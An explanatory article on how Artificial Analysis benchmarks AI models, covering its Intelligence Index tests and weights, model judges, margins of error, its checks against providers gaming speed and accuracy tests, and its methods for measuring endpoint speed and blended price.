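# Artificial Analysis: how it measures the intelligence, speed and price of AI models

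## The company, its income and its independence

Artificial Analysis tests AI models and the services that sell access to them, and publishes the results for free on its website. Its best-known product is the Intelligence Index, a score from 0 to 100 that averages several tests of a language model. The company also compares models on speed and price. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive, and George Cameron, the chief product officer, founded the company, which is based in San Francisco and has another office in Melbourne. Artificial Analysis' *The benchmark of AI* reports that the company has tested more than 500 models and more than 1,000 endpoints at over 100 providers.

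A provider is a company that hosts models, and an endpoint is one hosted model that customers reach over the internet. Providers usually charge by the token, the unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes. Labs are the companies that train models. Some labs keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) to themselves. Others let anyone download them, so many providers can host the same open-weight model, each at its own speed and price. A benchmark, or evaluation, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

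Many recent models also have an effort setting, ranging from low to max, that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The setting can matter as much as the choice of model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the Index in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, at a cost of $0.98 per test task, and 58 at max effort, at $10.04 per task.

Few people who quote a score like that will re-run the tests behind it, so its value depends on whether Artificial Analysis measures fairly and whether the companies it measures can fool it.

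### Origins

In 2023 Hill-Smith, who had studied law and computer science in Auckland and worked for the consultancy McKinsey, was building a legal research assistant. The tool worked in several stages, and Hill-Smith wanted to use the smallest adequate model for each. That meant weighing accuracy against speed and cost, but almost nobody was measuring all three independently. According to AI Engineer's *Micah Hill-Smith*, the first comparison dashboards date from early 2023. Cameron, whom Hill-Smith had met during an internship at Google, joined the project, and they launched the site in January 2024.

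The fullest account of what followed is a podcast interview with both founders, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). Its host, Shawn Wang, known as swyx, helped to publicise the site at its launch and is now an investor in the company, so the interview is friendly. The founders say the site began as a side project. Hill-Smith kept working on the legal tool, and the two of them paid for the tests themselves, which cost hundreds of dollars. Interest grew as labs released more models, especially after the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B drew developers' attention to the differences between providers.

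Labs publish their own scores, but Hill-Smith says Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself because each lab prompted its models in its own way, and when rivals are a few points apart, the prompt can decide the order. His example in the interview is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. As he remembers it, Google wrote 32 worked examples of step-by-step reasoning for every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, to put the model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4. Google's technical report instead describes the 32 as sampled lines of reasoning that were put to a vote. Either way, the score can't be fairly compared with one that came from simply asking the question. Artificial Analysis decided to put the same questions to every model in the same way, and it still does. Under the rules in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models get clear instructions and no worked examples.

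The founders later joined AI Grant, a start-up programme run by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who then funded a full seed round. It is uncertain how much they invested. The recruitment site Standout lists $3.5 million raised in total but gives no source. The company had just over 20 staff at the time of the interview. Artificial Analysis' *Strategic Projects Lead*, an undated job advertisement that appears to be more recent, gives a figure of more than 40 and mentions reaching about 80 within the year.

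### What the company sells

The company earns money in two ways. One is a subscription to data and advice. Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a price for small organisations of $417 a month per seat, which covers industry reports, data exports and automated access to the figures. Organisations with 150 or more employees negotiate a price and also get workshops, strategic advice and forecasts of the supply of computing power. Cameron told Latent Space that one of the standard reports helps large firms decide whether to pay for models by use, buy a managed service, or lease chips and run the models themselves.

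The other source of income is private benchmarking, in which customers pay for tests whose results Artificial Analysis does not publish. Some of these customers are ordinary enterprises, and others make AI products and want to know how good those products are. The company also invites model labs to contact it about "private benchmarking and launch support".

No one pays to appear on the public site. Hill-Smith says this has been the rule from the start. According to the subscription page, providers cannot pay for results, changes in method or a listing.

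### Clients, investors and suppliers

That rule forbids selling a rank, but some of the ranked companies are also customers. The clearest evidence is another Artificial Analysis job advertisement, *Forward Deployed Engineer*. The engineer runs the language-model tests, checks the accuracy of published results, and is also the main technical contact for "AI lab customers", who can raise questions about the method. According to the company's careers page, commercial staff manage client relationships with the companies building frontier AI.

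The founders reply that the business would be worthless without independence. This incentive is real, since a leaderboard that people believed was for sale would soon lose its readers and then its paying customers. But it guards better against crude favours than against bias in smaller judgments, such as which new test to adopt or how quickly to act on a client's complaint about a result. In those decisions, a customer's view might unintentionally carry more weight than a stranger's. The share of revenue that comes from ranked companies would help most in judging the risk, but the company's descriptions of its business leave it out.

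Artificial Analysis is not unusual here. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena, a rival leaderboard that ranks models by its users' votes, has reached $100 million in annualised revenue from a paid evaluation service. The labs have the greatest need for careful testing and the money to pay for it, so a benchmarking company that turned them all away would give up its most obvious customers.

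Investors are a second possible source of conflicts of interest. The company's advertisements list their affiliations without making clear which are current: Friedman with Meta, Gross with the lab SSI, Andrew Ng with Google Brain and Amazon, Adam D'Angelo with OpenAI, and Clem Delangue with Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. Another advertisement adds Guillermo Rauch of the software company Vercel. Several of these firms have models in the rankings. Hill-Smith calls Friedman and Gross strongly aligned with the company's mission, which is some reassurance but does not rule out a conflict. There is no sign that any investor has influenced a score, but the company's published rule covers payments by providers and does not cover investors' interests.

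The third conflict is that some of the tests come from companies that sell AI products. FrontierCode 2.0, a set of programming tasks from the start-up Cognition, counts for 15% of the Intelligence Index, and no test counts for more. Cognition sells Devin, an AI software engineer, and its *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reported annualised revenue of $492 million. The investor and podcast host Wang also lists Cognition among his current work. A further 5% of the Index comes from a test by Zapier, whose software automates tasks across business applications. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis also launched a separate Cyber Index, which measures how well models find and repair security flaws, with partners it calls the Cyber Index Alliance. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Vercel and Collinear AI each contributed a private benchmark, and IBM advised on scope and method, as did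 NVIDIA, which develops its own models.

Hill-Smith says such partnerships need care, and that the company is comfortable with them "with the right disclosure". In his view, labs have often released good test sets, which Artificial Analysis then used independently. The company names its suppliers and runs the tests itself. It attempts each FrontierCode task three times with its own software, and it uses a version of Zapier's test whose tasks are private. Running the tests itself removes the temptation to report a flattering score, but the supplier still decides what counts as a good task and a correct solution. The supplier also knows the tasks in a private test that others can't see. If Cognition ever wanted to train a model for the leaderboard, it would have an advantage that no rival has.

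### Checking what is behind an endpoint

An honest tester can also measure the wrong thing. In September 2024, HyperWrite, a small New York start-up, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model. A day later, Artificial Analysis reported that the released weights scored the same on MMLU as Meta's older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, on which Reflection was supposedly based. Matt Shumer, HyperWrite's chief executive, blamed a faulty upload and gave selected testers access to a private endpoint. Artificial Analysis saw better results there, though still short of the original claims, but said it could not verify exactly what it had tested. It also publicly asked why HyperWrite had released one version and hosted another.

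Shumer apologised on 10 September for getting ahead of himself, VentureBeat (2024) reported. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied training data, admitted that he had not been able to reproduce the scores he had passed on. Some users suspected that the private endpoint was serving Anthropic's Claude. According to VentureBeat, Chaudhary denied this in a later post-mortem. Whether or not the suspicion was correct, someone testing through a private endpoint has no way of knowing which model it serves.

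The company's main defence is what its founders call a mystery shopper policy. It opens accounts that do not use its own domain and runs both its intelligence and speed tests through them, so that a lab cannot tell its requests from an ordinary customer's. The company tells the labs that it does this. Hill-Smith says that none has objected and that every lab wants to be sure its competitors cannot cheat either.

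For speed measurements, Artificial Analysis sets out the procedure in more detail. The main account and the independent accounts send identical requests to the same endpoint. If the results differ materially, staff investigate before they draw a conclusion. Behind the procedure stand the company's Integrity Terms, which bind every provider with a listed endpoint that charges by use. They forbid a provider to:

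- recognise the company's traffic, whether by account, internet address, content or pattern of requests, and treat it differently;
- send that traffic to reserved hardware, priority queues or regions that are not generally available;
- serve a model that differs from the advertised one, including in its quantization (storing the parameters less precisely, which makes a model faster and can make it worse);
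- process the company's requests in unusually small batches, which speeds up each one.

Artificial Analysis allows features that any customer can have, such as caching or a published faster tier. On request, a provider must confirm which version of the model it is serving and at what precision. If the company detects or reasonably suspects special treatment, it may withhold the measurements, or repeat them from an ordinary account and publish the new results instead. It may also remove the endpoint, suspend the provider from every leaderboard, or announce publicly what the provider did.

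The terms name no offender, and no delisting under them has become widely known. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the company can remove a listing for any reason and public disclosure is optional.

The checks are good at catching a provider that gives a known account better service than it gives the public, but they are weaker against other kinds of cheating. A provider that recognised the test requests by their content would treat both accounts alike, and the comparison would show no difference. The company makes this harder by drawing its prompts from a large and varied pool. Comparing accounts also cannot expose a provider that quietly serves a degraded model to all its customers. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes a separate check for this, which compares each provider's version of a model with a copy that the company hosts itself.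 This check works only for open-weight models, and the company applies it to a selection of them. Staff also test some models before release, when there is no public endpoint, so an anonymous check of those models has to wait for the launch.

These measures don't address what Hill-Smith considers the biggest problem, which is that labs aim for a test once everyone watches it. He means that they can work on the tested skill in many legitimate ways, not that they train on the test questions. The score may then rise faster than the model's general usefulness. His example is competition mathematics, where models became exceptional but only partly improved at the work people wanted from them. Testing through an anonymous account doesn't help, because the lab serves the same model to everyone.

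Hill-Smith sees no solution except to keep building new tests. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) also gave private tests more weight in the Index "to prevent gaming", and since October tests with private questions or withheld answers have made up 60% of it. Although a lab cannot memorise answers it has never seen, it can still train on thousands of tasks of the same kind, and the gain would look the same on the leaderboard as a general improvement.

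## How the Intelligence Index is calculated

The Index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis runs nine tests on a model, expresses each result as a share between 0 and 1, multiplies that share by the test's weight and adds up the products. The tests fall into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25 of the 100 points. Artificial Analysis gives this line-up for version 5.0.1, which dates from November 2026:

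| Category | Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Scoring | Weight | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 1 | Elo rating from rubric and pairwise grading | 15% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | Share of objectives met; zero if the model breaks a guardrail | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | Share of attempts that meet every criterion | 5% | No |
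| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | Weighted rubric score; zero after any failed blocking check | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | Share of attempts that pass every check | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | Share of attempts that pass every check | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 5 | Share of correct answers | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 1 | Accuracy (10%) and non-hallucination (5%) | 15% | Yes |
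| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | Share of correct answers | 10% | No |

In AutomationBench-AA, a model carries out office workflows in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Salesforce. GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents. In both Terminal-Bench tests, a model works by typing commands. One test covers software and system administration, and the other covers scientific research. CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

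Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 58 at max effort, the highest total when version 5 of the index came out. According to Artificial Analysis, the model's 46% on FrontierCode earned it 6.9 of 15 possible points, its 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science earned 8.9 of 15, and its 68% on HLE-Diamond earned 6.8 of 10.

Strict marking partly explains why even the leading model scores so far below 100. The 100 tasks in GDP.pdf have 1,275 criteria in total, or about 13 each, and an attempt that misses any one of them gets no credit. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about a quarter of its attempts. The best model at launch passed 33%.

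### Shared settings and agent software

Artificial Analysis uses the same prompts and marking rules for every model. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the model's lab recommends another value. Reasoning models can write as many tokens as their lab allows, while other models are limited to 16,384. The software retries requests that fail for technical reasons up to 30 times, and staff review any that still fail. A closed model can lose points when every service offering it blocks a question, but the company considers this effect negligible.

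Most of the tests use a measure called pass@1, the share of all attempts that succeed:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here k is the number of attempts across all tasks, and each p is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A model that solves a task once in three attempts gets a third of the credit for it. Repeating tasks makes the average less variable without giving the model extra chances to earn full credit.

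In six of the tests, worth 70% of the Index, models work as agents, acting in steps and seeing the result of each step before choosing the next. Software called a harness passes the model's commands to an isolated computer, returns the output, and stops when the model submits its work or runs out of turns. Artificial Analysis uses its own open-source harness, Stirrup, for AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and CritPt, and mini-swe-agent for the two terminal tests. The turn limit ranges from 50 on CritPt to 1,000 on Terminal-Bench-Science.

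Running every model in the same harness makes the comparison fairer, but the score then measures only how well a model works in that harness. Labs sell coding products with software tuned to their own models, and a model may do better there than in Stirrup, so someone choosing between finished products needs a test of those products.

### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase simulates office projects that last several weeks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months developing the tasks. The four projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. A model has to find what it needs in these files, which sometimes contradict one another, and produce a spreadsheet, presentation or memo. It does each of the 91 tasks in a separate run. Later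 tasks may come with a standard version of the earlier work, so that earlier mistakes do not affect them.

The grading has two parts. A rubric lists yes-or-no checks, such as whether the model used the right evidence. In the pairwise part, a model judge (a language model that grades other models' work) compares two submissions for the same task and picks the one with the better analysis, or declares a tie. Separate comparisons cover presentation. Both parts are useful because polished work can be wrong. At launch, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every rubric check on only 3% of tasks.

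Artificial Analysis then combines everything into an Elo rating, a number fitted to the results of head-to-head comparisons. To include the rubric, it stages artificial matches between models based on their rubric results. Only differences between Elo ratings carry meaning, so the scale needs a fixed point, and the company sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of d points should win a share p of its comparisons:

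p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Version 1.1 of the test accounts for unreliable judges with a method called Crowd-BT. If a judge's reliability is η, the expected share of wins becomes ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p). A judge with η = 1 picks winners at the rate the ratings predict, while one with η = 0.5 chooses at random. The company estimates η from past judgments. The change altered the ratings but mostly preserved their order.

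To enter the Index, the rating has to become a share:

share = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range 0 to 1

Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the test at the launch of version 5 with an Elo score of 1812. Its share is 1312 / 2000 = 0.656, which earns 9.8 of the 15 points. One Index point corresponds to about 133 Elo points, and a model with that lead over another wins roughly two in three comparisons between them.

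Artificial Analysis chose the values 500 and 2000, and they affect the index as much as the official weight does. If the company divided by 1000 instead of 2000, the same gap between two models would count double. It reserves the right to change these values as models improve.

Elo ratings also change when new models join the comparisons. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes the rating it uses for the Index when it adds a model, while the leaderboard rating keeps changing. Raschka (2026) explains in *AA Intelligence Index* that this is one reason the published results do not always add up to the official total. The discrepancy can be tiny. For example, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* now lists Sonnet 5.5 at 1811, which differs from the frozen rating by the equivalent of less than a hundredth of an Index point.

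### FrontierCode 2.0

Many coding benchmarks accept any code that passes automated tests. Maintainers, who decide what enters an open-source project, have stricter standards. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. They could ask for revisions if a change did not work, broke other code or was of poor quality. They would have rejected many changes that had passed the tests.

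Cognition's FrontierCode aims to hold code to the maintainers' standard. Each of its 132 tasks calls for a change to a real open-source project. Automated tests hidden from the model check the result, and a model judge applies a rubric. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the rubric in the previous version covered correct behaviour, no damage to existing functions, clean style and respect for the project's conventions. For the first version, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers took part and that each task took 40 hours of work.

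Some checks are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking check or if there is evidence that the model looked up the solution. Other attempts receive a weighted score from the rubric. For example, if two of a model's three attempts at a task score 0.9 and 0.6 and the third fails a blocking check, the task score is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

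This is closer to what a software team wants than a simple pass mark. It also makes the score depend on which faults the rubric classes as blocking and which as minor, and few people can check those choices when the test is private.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience measures a model's factual knowledge and whether it declines to answer when it lacks that knowledge. Its questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

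Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the two measures that enter the Index. With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all questions, so a model that knows a great deal can still have a very high hallucination rate. In the original tests, GPT-5 at high effort tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

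A model that answers 1,200 of the 3,000 questions correctly, 60 partially and 540 incorrectly, and declines the other 1,200, has an accuracy of 40%, worth 4 of 10 points. Its hallucination rate is 30%, because it answered incorrectly on 540 of the 1,800 questions it didn't get fully right. Its non-hallucination rate is therefore 70%, worth 3.5 of 5 points. The test adds 7.5 points to its Index score.

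A model that declined every question would have an accuracy and a hallucination rate of zero, so it would get no points for accuracy and the full 5 for not hallucinating. A model that always guessed, and was right 40% of the time, would get only 4 points in total. Jackson and colleagues recognised a similar weakness in their own headline score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A model that refused every question would have come fourth of 36. No real model came close to refusing everything, and even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. Still, a lab could gain some points by making a model more reluctant to answer. For the model in the worked example, one more guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above about 53%. That seems a reasonable threshold for a tool that people consult for facts, though a user who wants a best guess might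 disagree.

### Models as judges

AI models grade five of the tests, which make up 60% of the Index. AA-Briefcase uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An OpenAI model is the only judge for the other four (AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond, FrontierCode and GDP.pdf), which make up 45% of the Index. If judges are biased toward their own model family, OpenAI's models would benefit.

The risk is greatest where the judge has the most discretion. The judge has little on AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, where it compares a short answer with a reference answer. FrontierCode's rubric gives it more discretion, and if it wrongly finds that a change fails a blocking criterion, the whole attempt scores zero.

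To limit bias, Artificial Analysis hides each model's name from the judge on GDP.pdf, though the judge might still favour a familiar style. On AA-Briefcase, one of a panel of three judges decides each rubric check, and the same judge decides that check for every model, so a harsh judge is equally harsh to all of them. The panel reduces favouritism but doesn't eliminate it, and labs such as Meta and Alibaba have no model among the judges.

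The company also checks its judge models against human graders. Jackson and colleagues tried four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, as graders for AA-Omniscience and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with human graders. The company selected the current judge, a later model called GPT-5.6 Luna, for HLE-style questions after checking it against human judgment. An earlier test of office work used a Gemini model as the judge, and extensive checks found no self-preference in it, according to the show notes to the Latent Space interview.

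At the launch of version 5, no OpenAI model led any of the four tests that an OpenAI model grades alone. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full came first on the fourth, GDP.pdf. These results make a large bias towards OpenAI unlikely, but there could still be a bias of a point or two, which could decide a close ranking.

Changes in grading can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. In August 2026 the company replaced the judges on three tests with GPT-5.6 Luna and adopted a corrected grader for a fourth. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly and that the order of models stayed largely the same. The next month it gave programs in another test 300 seconds to run instead of 60, because correct but slow code had failed under the old limit.

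### How precise the score is

The founders told Latent Space that they repeat tests until the Index is accurate to about plus or minus 1 point at 95% confidence. They were describing version 3, whose ten tests have all since been changed or removed. The description of version 5.0.1 does not appear to give a new margin of error.

Their claim also covers only the uncertainty from variation between runs. A reasoning model answers a little differently each time, so its score varies, and repeating the test reduces that noise. Repeats don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few tasks. Forty physics problems are a small sample of physics, and a different forty, equally well chosen, would give a different score.

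A rough calculation shows the size of this second uncertainty. If the tasks are independent and a model always solves half of them and never solves the rest, the standard error of a test with n tasks is 0.5 / √n. Multiplying this by the test's weight gives the error in Index points.

| Test | Tasks | Standard error of the test | Error in Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2% | 0.62 |
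| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 6.0% | 0.90 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 7.9% | 0.79 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.16 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1.5 points here. A 95% interval would be about 3 points either way, before counting the other four tests. Assuming a 50% success rate gives the largest possible error, and the error would be smaller for a model that fails most tasks. AA-Briefcase would add to the error, probably by more than 91 independent tasks would, because its 91 tasks come from only four projects and share files.

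The run-to-run noise is smaller. Even if a model had a 50% chance of success on every attempt in these five tests, the standard error across repeated runs would be only about 0.8 points. Real models vary less than this because they solve some tasks every time and others never, so the founders' margin might well still hold for this kind of noise.

Artificial Analysis does publish intervals for AA-Briefcase. For the leading models, they are about 10 Elo points either way, which is less than a tenth of an Index point. But the company notes that its intervals for a similar test of video design reflect the sampling of comparisons and leave out variation between tasks or repeated runs. If the same is true of AA-Briefcase, the narrow interval is little help in predicting how a model would do on a fifth project.

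Comparisons between models are more reliable than these figures imply, because both models face the same tasks. If a test happens to contain unusually hard problems, both scores fall and the gap changes less. If the two models' results were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. It drops to 1.5 if the results have a correlation of 0.5, and to a little under 1 if the correlation is 0.8. The one-point gap between the two leading models when version 5 came out is too small to establish which is better. A gap of 5 points very probably reflects a real difference on this kind of task.

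### Private questions and answers

The five private tests, whose questions or answers are withheld, make up 60% of the index's weight. Secrecy guards against deliberate gaming and against test questions accidentally ending up in training data, as can happen with public tests.

Some benchmarks are kept more secret than others. The tasks, files and rubrics of AA-Briefcase are all unpublished. For CritPt, the company keeps secret which 40 of the 70 problems count, and a server run by CritPt's developers marks the answers. The company excluded the other 30 because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. Excluding them also keeps CritPt from becoming saturated, which happens when leading models score too high for a test to separate them. A model that scores 72% on the 40 problems would score 84% on all 70 if it also solved the excluded 30.

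To test a closed model, Artificial Analysis has to send even the private questions to servers controlled by the lab or its hosting partner. The model under test does not receive the reference answers or rubrics, but the models that judge its responses do. On AA-Omniscience, AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode, those judges come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the reference answers and rubrics also leave Artificial Analysis.

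When questions are kept secret, outsiders can no longer check them for mistakes, and benchmarks contain many. When the company revised AA-LCR, its own 100-question test of reading long documents, it corrected 16 answers in the key of what was a public dataset. The revisions of AA-Omniscience and CritPt also fixed faulty questions. Someone who suspects a mistake in a current private question usually has no way to see the question.

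Outsiders can still run the four public tests, read the published prompts and inspect Stirrup's code. They can also study an example AA-Briefcase project, which does not count towards the score, and a public sample of AA-Omniscience questions. Jackson and colleagues chose the original sample, a tenth of the questions, so that models' results on it closely matched their results on the full set. They considered it large enough to check a model's overall result, but too small to give reliable results in a single field such as law or health.

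## How speed, price and cost are measured

Alongside the Index, Artificial Analysis measures how quickly endpoints respond and calculates what models cost to use. Speed and cost depend on the provider as well as the model.

### The speed test

Every six hours, Artificial Analysis sends a new set of requests to the endpoints of all current models. Each endpoint in a run gets the same requests. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* lists four workloads:

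- a single request of about 1,000 input tokens;
- a single request of about 10,000 input tokens;
- a single request of about 100,000 input tokens;
- an agent task with several turns, taken from the company's tests of coding, knowledge work and automation.

The company sends requests in parallel, to resemble normal use. It also varies the prompts, because speed depends on the text. Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts the next few tokens and the full model checks them together. Drafted tokens pass the check more often when the text is predictable, so predictable text is generated faster.

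For each run, the company takes the median result for each workload. It averages these medians over five days, then averages the workloads with equal weight. If an endpoint's five-day averages are 80, 70, 40 and 50 tokens per second, its headline speed is 60. When an endpoint cannot accept the 100,000-token request, the company averages only the other workloads. If the 40 came from that request, leaving it out would raise the headline speed to about 67, although the endpoint would be no faster.

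Four of the published measures matter most:

- Time to first token is the wait, in seconds, between sending a request and receiving any token. With a reasoning model, this may be a token of its reasoning.
- Time to first answer token is the wait until the answer itself begins, so it includes the reasoning.
- Output speed is the number of output tokens, including reasoning, divided by the time from sending the request to receiving the last token.
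- Endpoint error rate is the share of requests in the past five days that failed on the endpoint's side. Rate limits and timeouts count as failures, but safety blocks do not.

### What changed in November 2026

Before 3 November, output speed left out the wait for the first token. Suppose the first token takes 10 seconds and 1,000 tokens then arrive over the next 10 seconds. The old measure gives 1,000 / 10 = 100 tokens per second, and the new one gives 1,000 / 20 = 50. The old figure is closer to what a person sees while reading along, but the new one is more useful for an agent, which usually needs the whole reply before its next step.

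The company also stopped counting every model's output with one OpenAI tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and now uses the counts that providers report. As a result, a model whose tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens will show a higher speed even if it takes just as long to deliver that text. This doesn't affect comparisons between providers of the same model, but it makes small speed differences between models hard to interpret. Because of these changes, speeds from before and after 3 November aren't directly comparable.

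Failed requests now count as a speed of zero, but reporting the median reduces their effect. If four requests run at 48, 50, 52 and 54 tokens per second and a fifth fails, the median is 50, compared with 51 if the failure were ignored. An unreliable endpoint can therefore still rank as fast. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which covers an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z AI, Baseten's fast endpoint is among the three quickest of 28 but has an error rate of 18.9%.

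All requests come from a single Google Cloud region in Iowa, which favours providers with servers nearby. The extra network delay hardly matters when a model reasons for a minute, but it can matter for short replies. Customers in Europe or Asia may also reach different servers with different loads, which a test from Iowa cannot measure. The company is considering more locations.

### Why the same model runs at different speeds

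The 28 endpoints for GLM-5.3 take between 5.6 and 26.7 minutes per Index task. The times differ partly because a provider can run many customers' requests on a chip at once, which makes each token cheaper to produce but slows down each request.

Chips also differ in speed. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* reports that AMD's MI355X chip can process 38,497 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, while giving each user 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI300X* reports 8,067 tokens per second for AMD's older MI300X at the same speed per user. Cerebras, which designs its own chips, takes 0.9 minutes per Index task with this model, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The next fastest provider, SambaNova, takes 3.0 minutes.

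Some providers let customers pay more for a faster endpoint. Supernova's ordinary GLM-5.3 endpoint takes 11.3 minutes and costs $2.22 per task, while its fast endpoint takes 5.6 minutes and costs $9.85.

The speed listed for a model is usually measured on its creator's endpoint, which can mislead when others host the same weights. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* calls the model "notably slow" because it takes 26.5 minutes per task through Z AI, compared with a median of 14.7 for similar models. Yet 18 of the model's 28 endpoints are faster than that median.

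Artificial Analysis also tests hardware directly. Its *System Load Test (AA-SLT) Methodology* describes a test that raises the number of parallel queries in three-minute phases until the system's total output stops growing. A newer test replays recorded coding-agent sessions and compares a system's total throughput with the speed each agent gets. According to the *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the company also reports throughput per megawatt and per dollar of chip rental. Both tests measure output speed only after the first token arrives, so their results are not comparable with the new endpoint speeds.

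### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Providers can also change how well a model works. The best-known way is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 8, for instance, halves the data a chip has to read.

In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison discussed Artificial Analysis results that showed large differences between 11 hosts of gpt-oss-120b. Six scored 93.3% on the same test, Azure scored 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored 36.7%.

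In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index to track such differences. The company hosts its own reference copy of a model at the precision the lab recommends. It tests the reference and every endpoint on tool calling (500 tasks), hard reasoning (250 questions) and recall from long documents (25 questions). It expresses each endpoint's results as percentages of the reference's and averages the three. An endpoint counts as below the reference only if its whole 95% confidence interval is under 100%.

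Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) gives results measured between 8 October and 4 November:

| Model | Endpoints | Below reference | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 22 | 0 | 97.5 to 101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2 to 99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6 to 104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2 to 104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0 to 101.5 |
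| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4 to 99.9 |

Most of the causes the company found were ordinary configuration choices and bugs. One GLM-5.3 endpoint cut off output at 16,384 tokens, often before the model had finished reasoning, and scored 7.6% on the reasoning test, compared with 63.6% for the reference. Two Muse Spark Open endpoints returned values such as booking IDs as numbers when the tool required text, so many tasks failed.

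Quantization reduced accuracy less than its reputation suggests. All three GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints with 4-bit weights performed in line with an 8-bit reference, though three endpoints is a small sample. The test's confidence intervals also averaged about ±4 points, so an endpoint that had lost 3% of its accuracy would usually pass.

The overall score can also hide a serious fault. An endpoint that scored 7.6% on the reasoning test and matched the reference on the other two would still get about 71, even though it would be almost useless for long reasoning. The results apply only to the date of testing, so a provider may have fixed or introduced a fault since.

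### List price and blended price

The list price is what a provider charges per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. Most providers also offer a lower rate for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored for reuse. Agents benefit greatly from this discount because they resend the growing record of their work at every turn.

To get a single number, Artificial Analysis calculates a blended price. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* assumes cached input, other input and output in the ratio 7:2:1. For a model that charges $0.50, $5 and $25 per million tokens, this gives:

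0.7 × $0.50 + 0.2 × $5 + 0.1 × $25 = $3.85

The result depends heavily on the assumed mix. The site still sorts closed models into price classes using an older blend of three parts input to one part output, which would put the same model at $10.

A cut to the cached rate can make the blended price fall by a larger percentage than the input and output prices. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for input and $40 for output, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. The cached rate fell further, from $1.00 to $0.40, so the blended price fell by about 24%, from $7.70 to $5.88.

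### Cost per task

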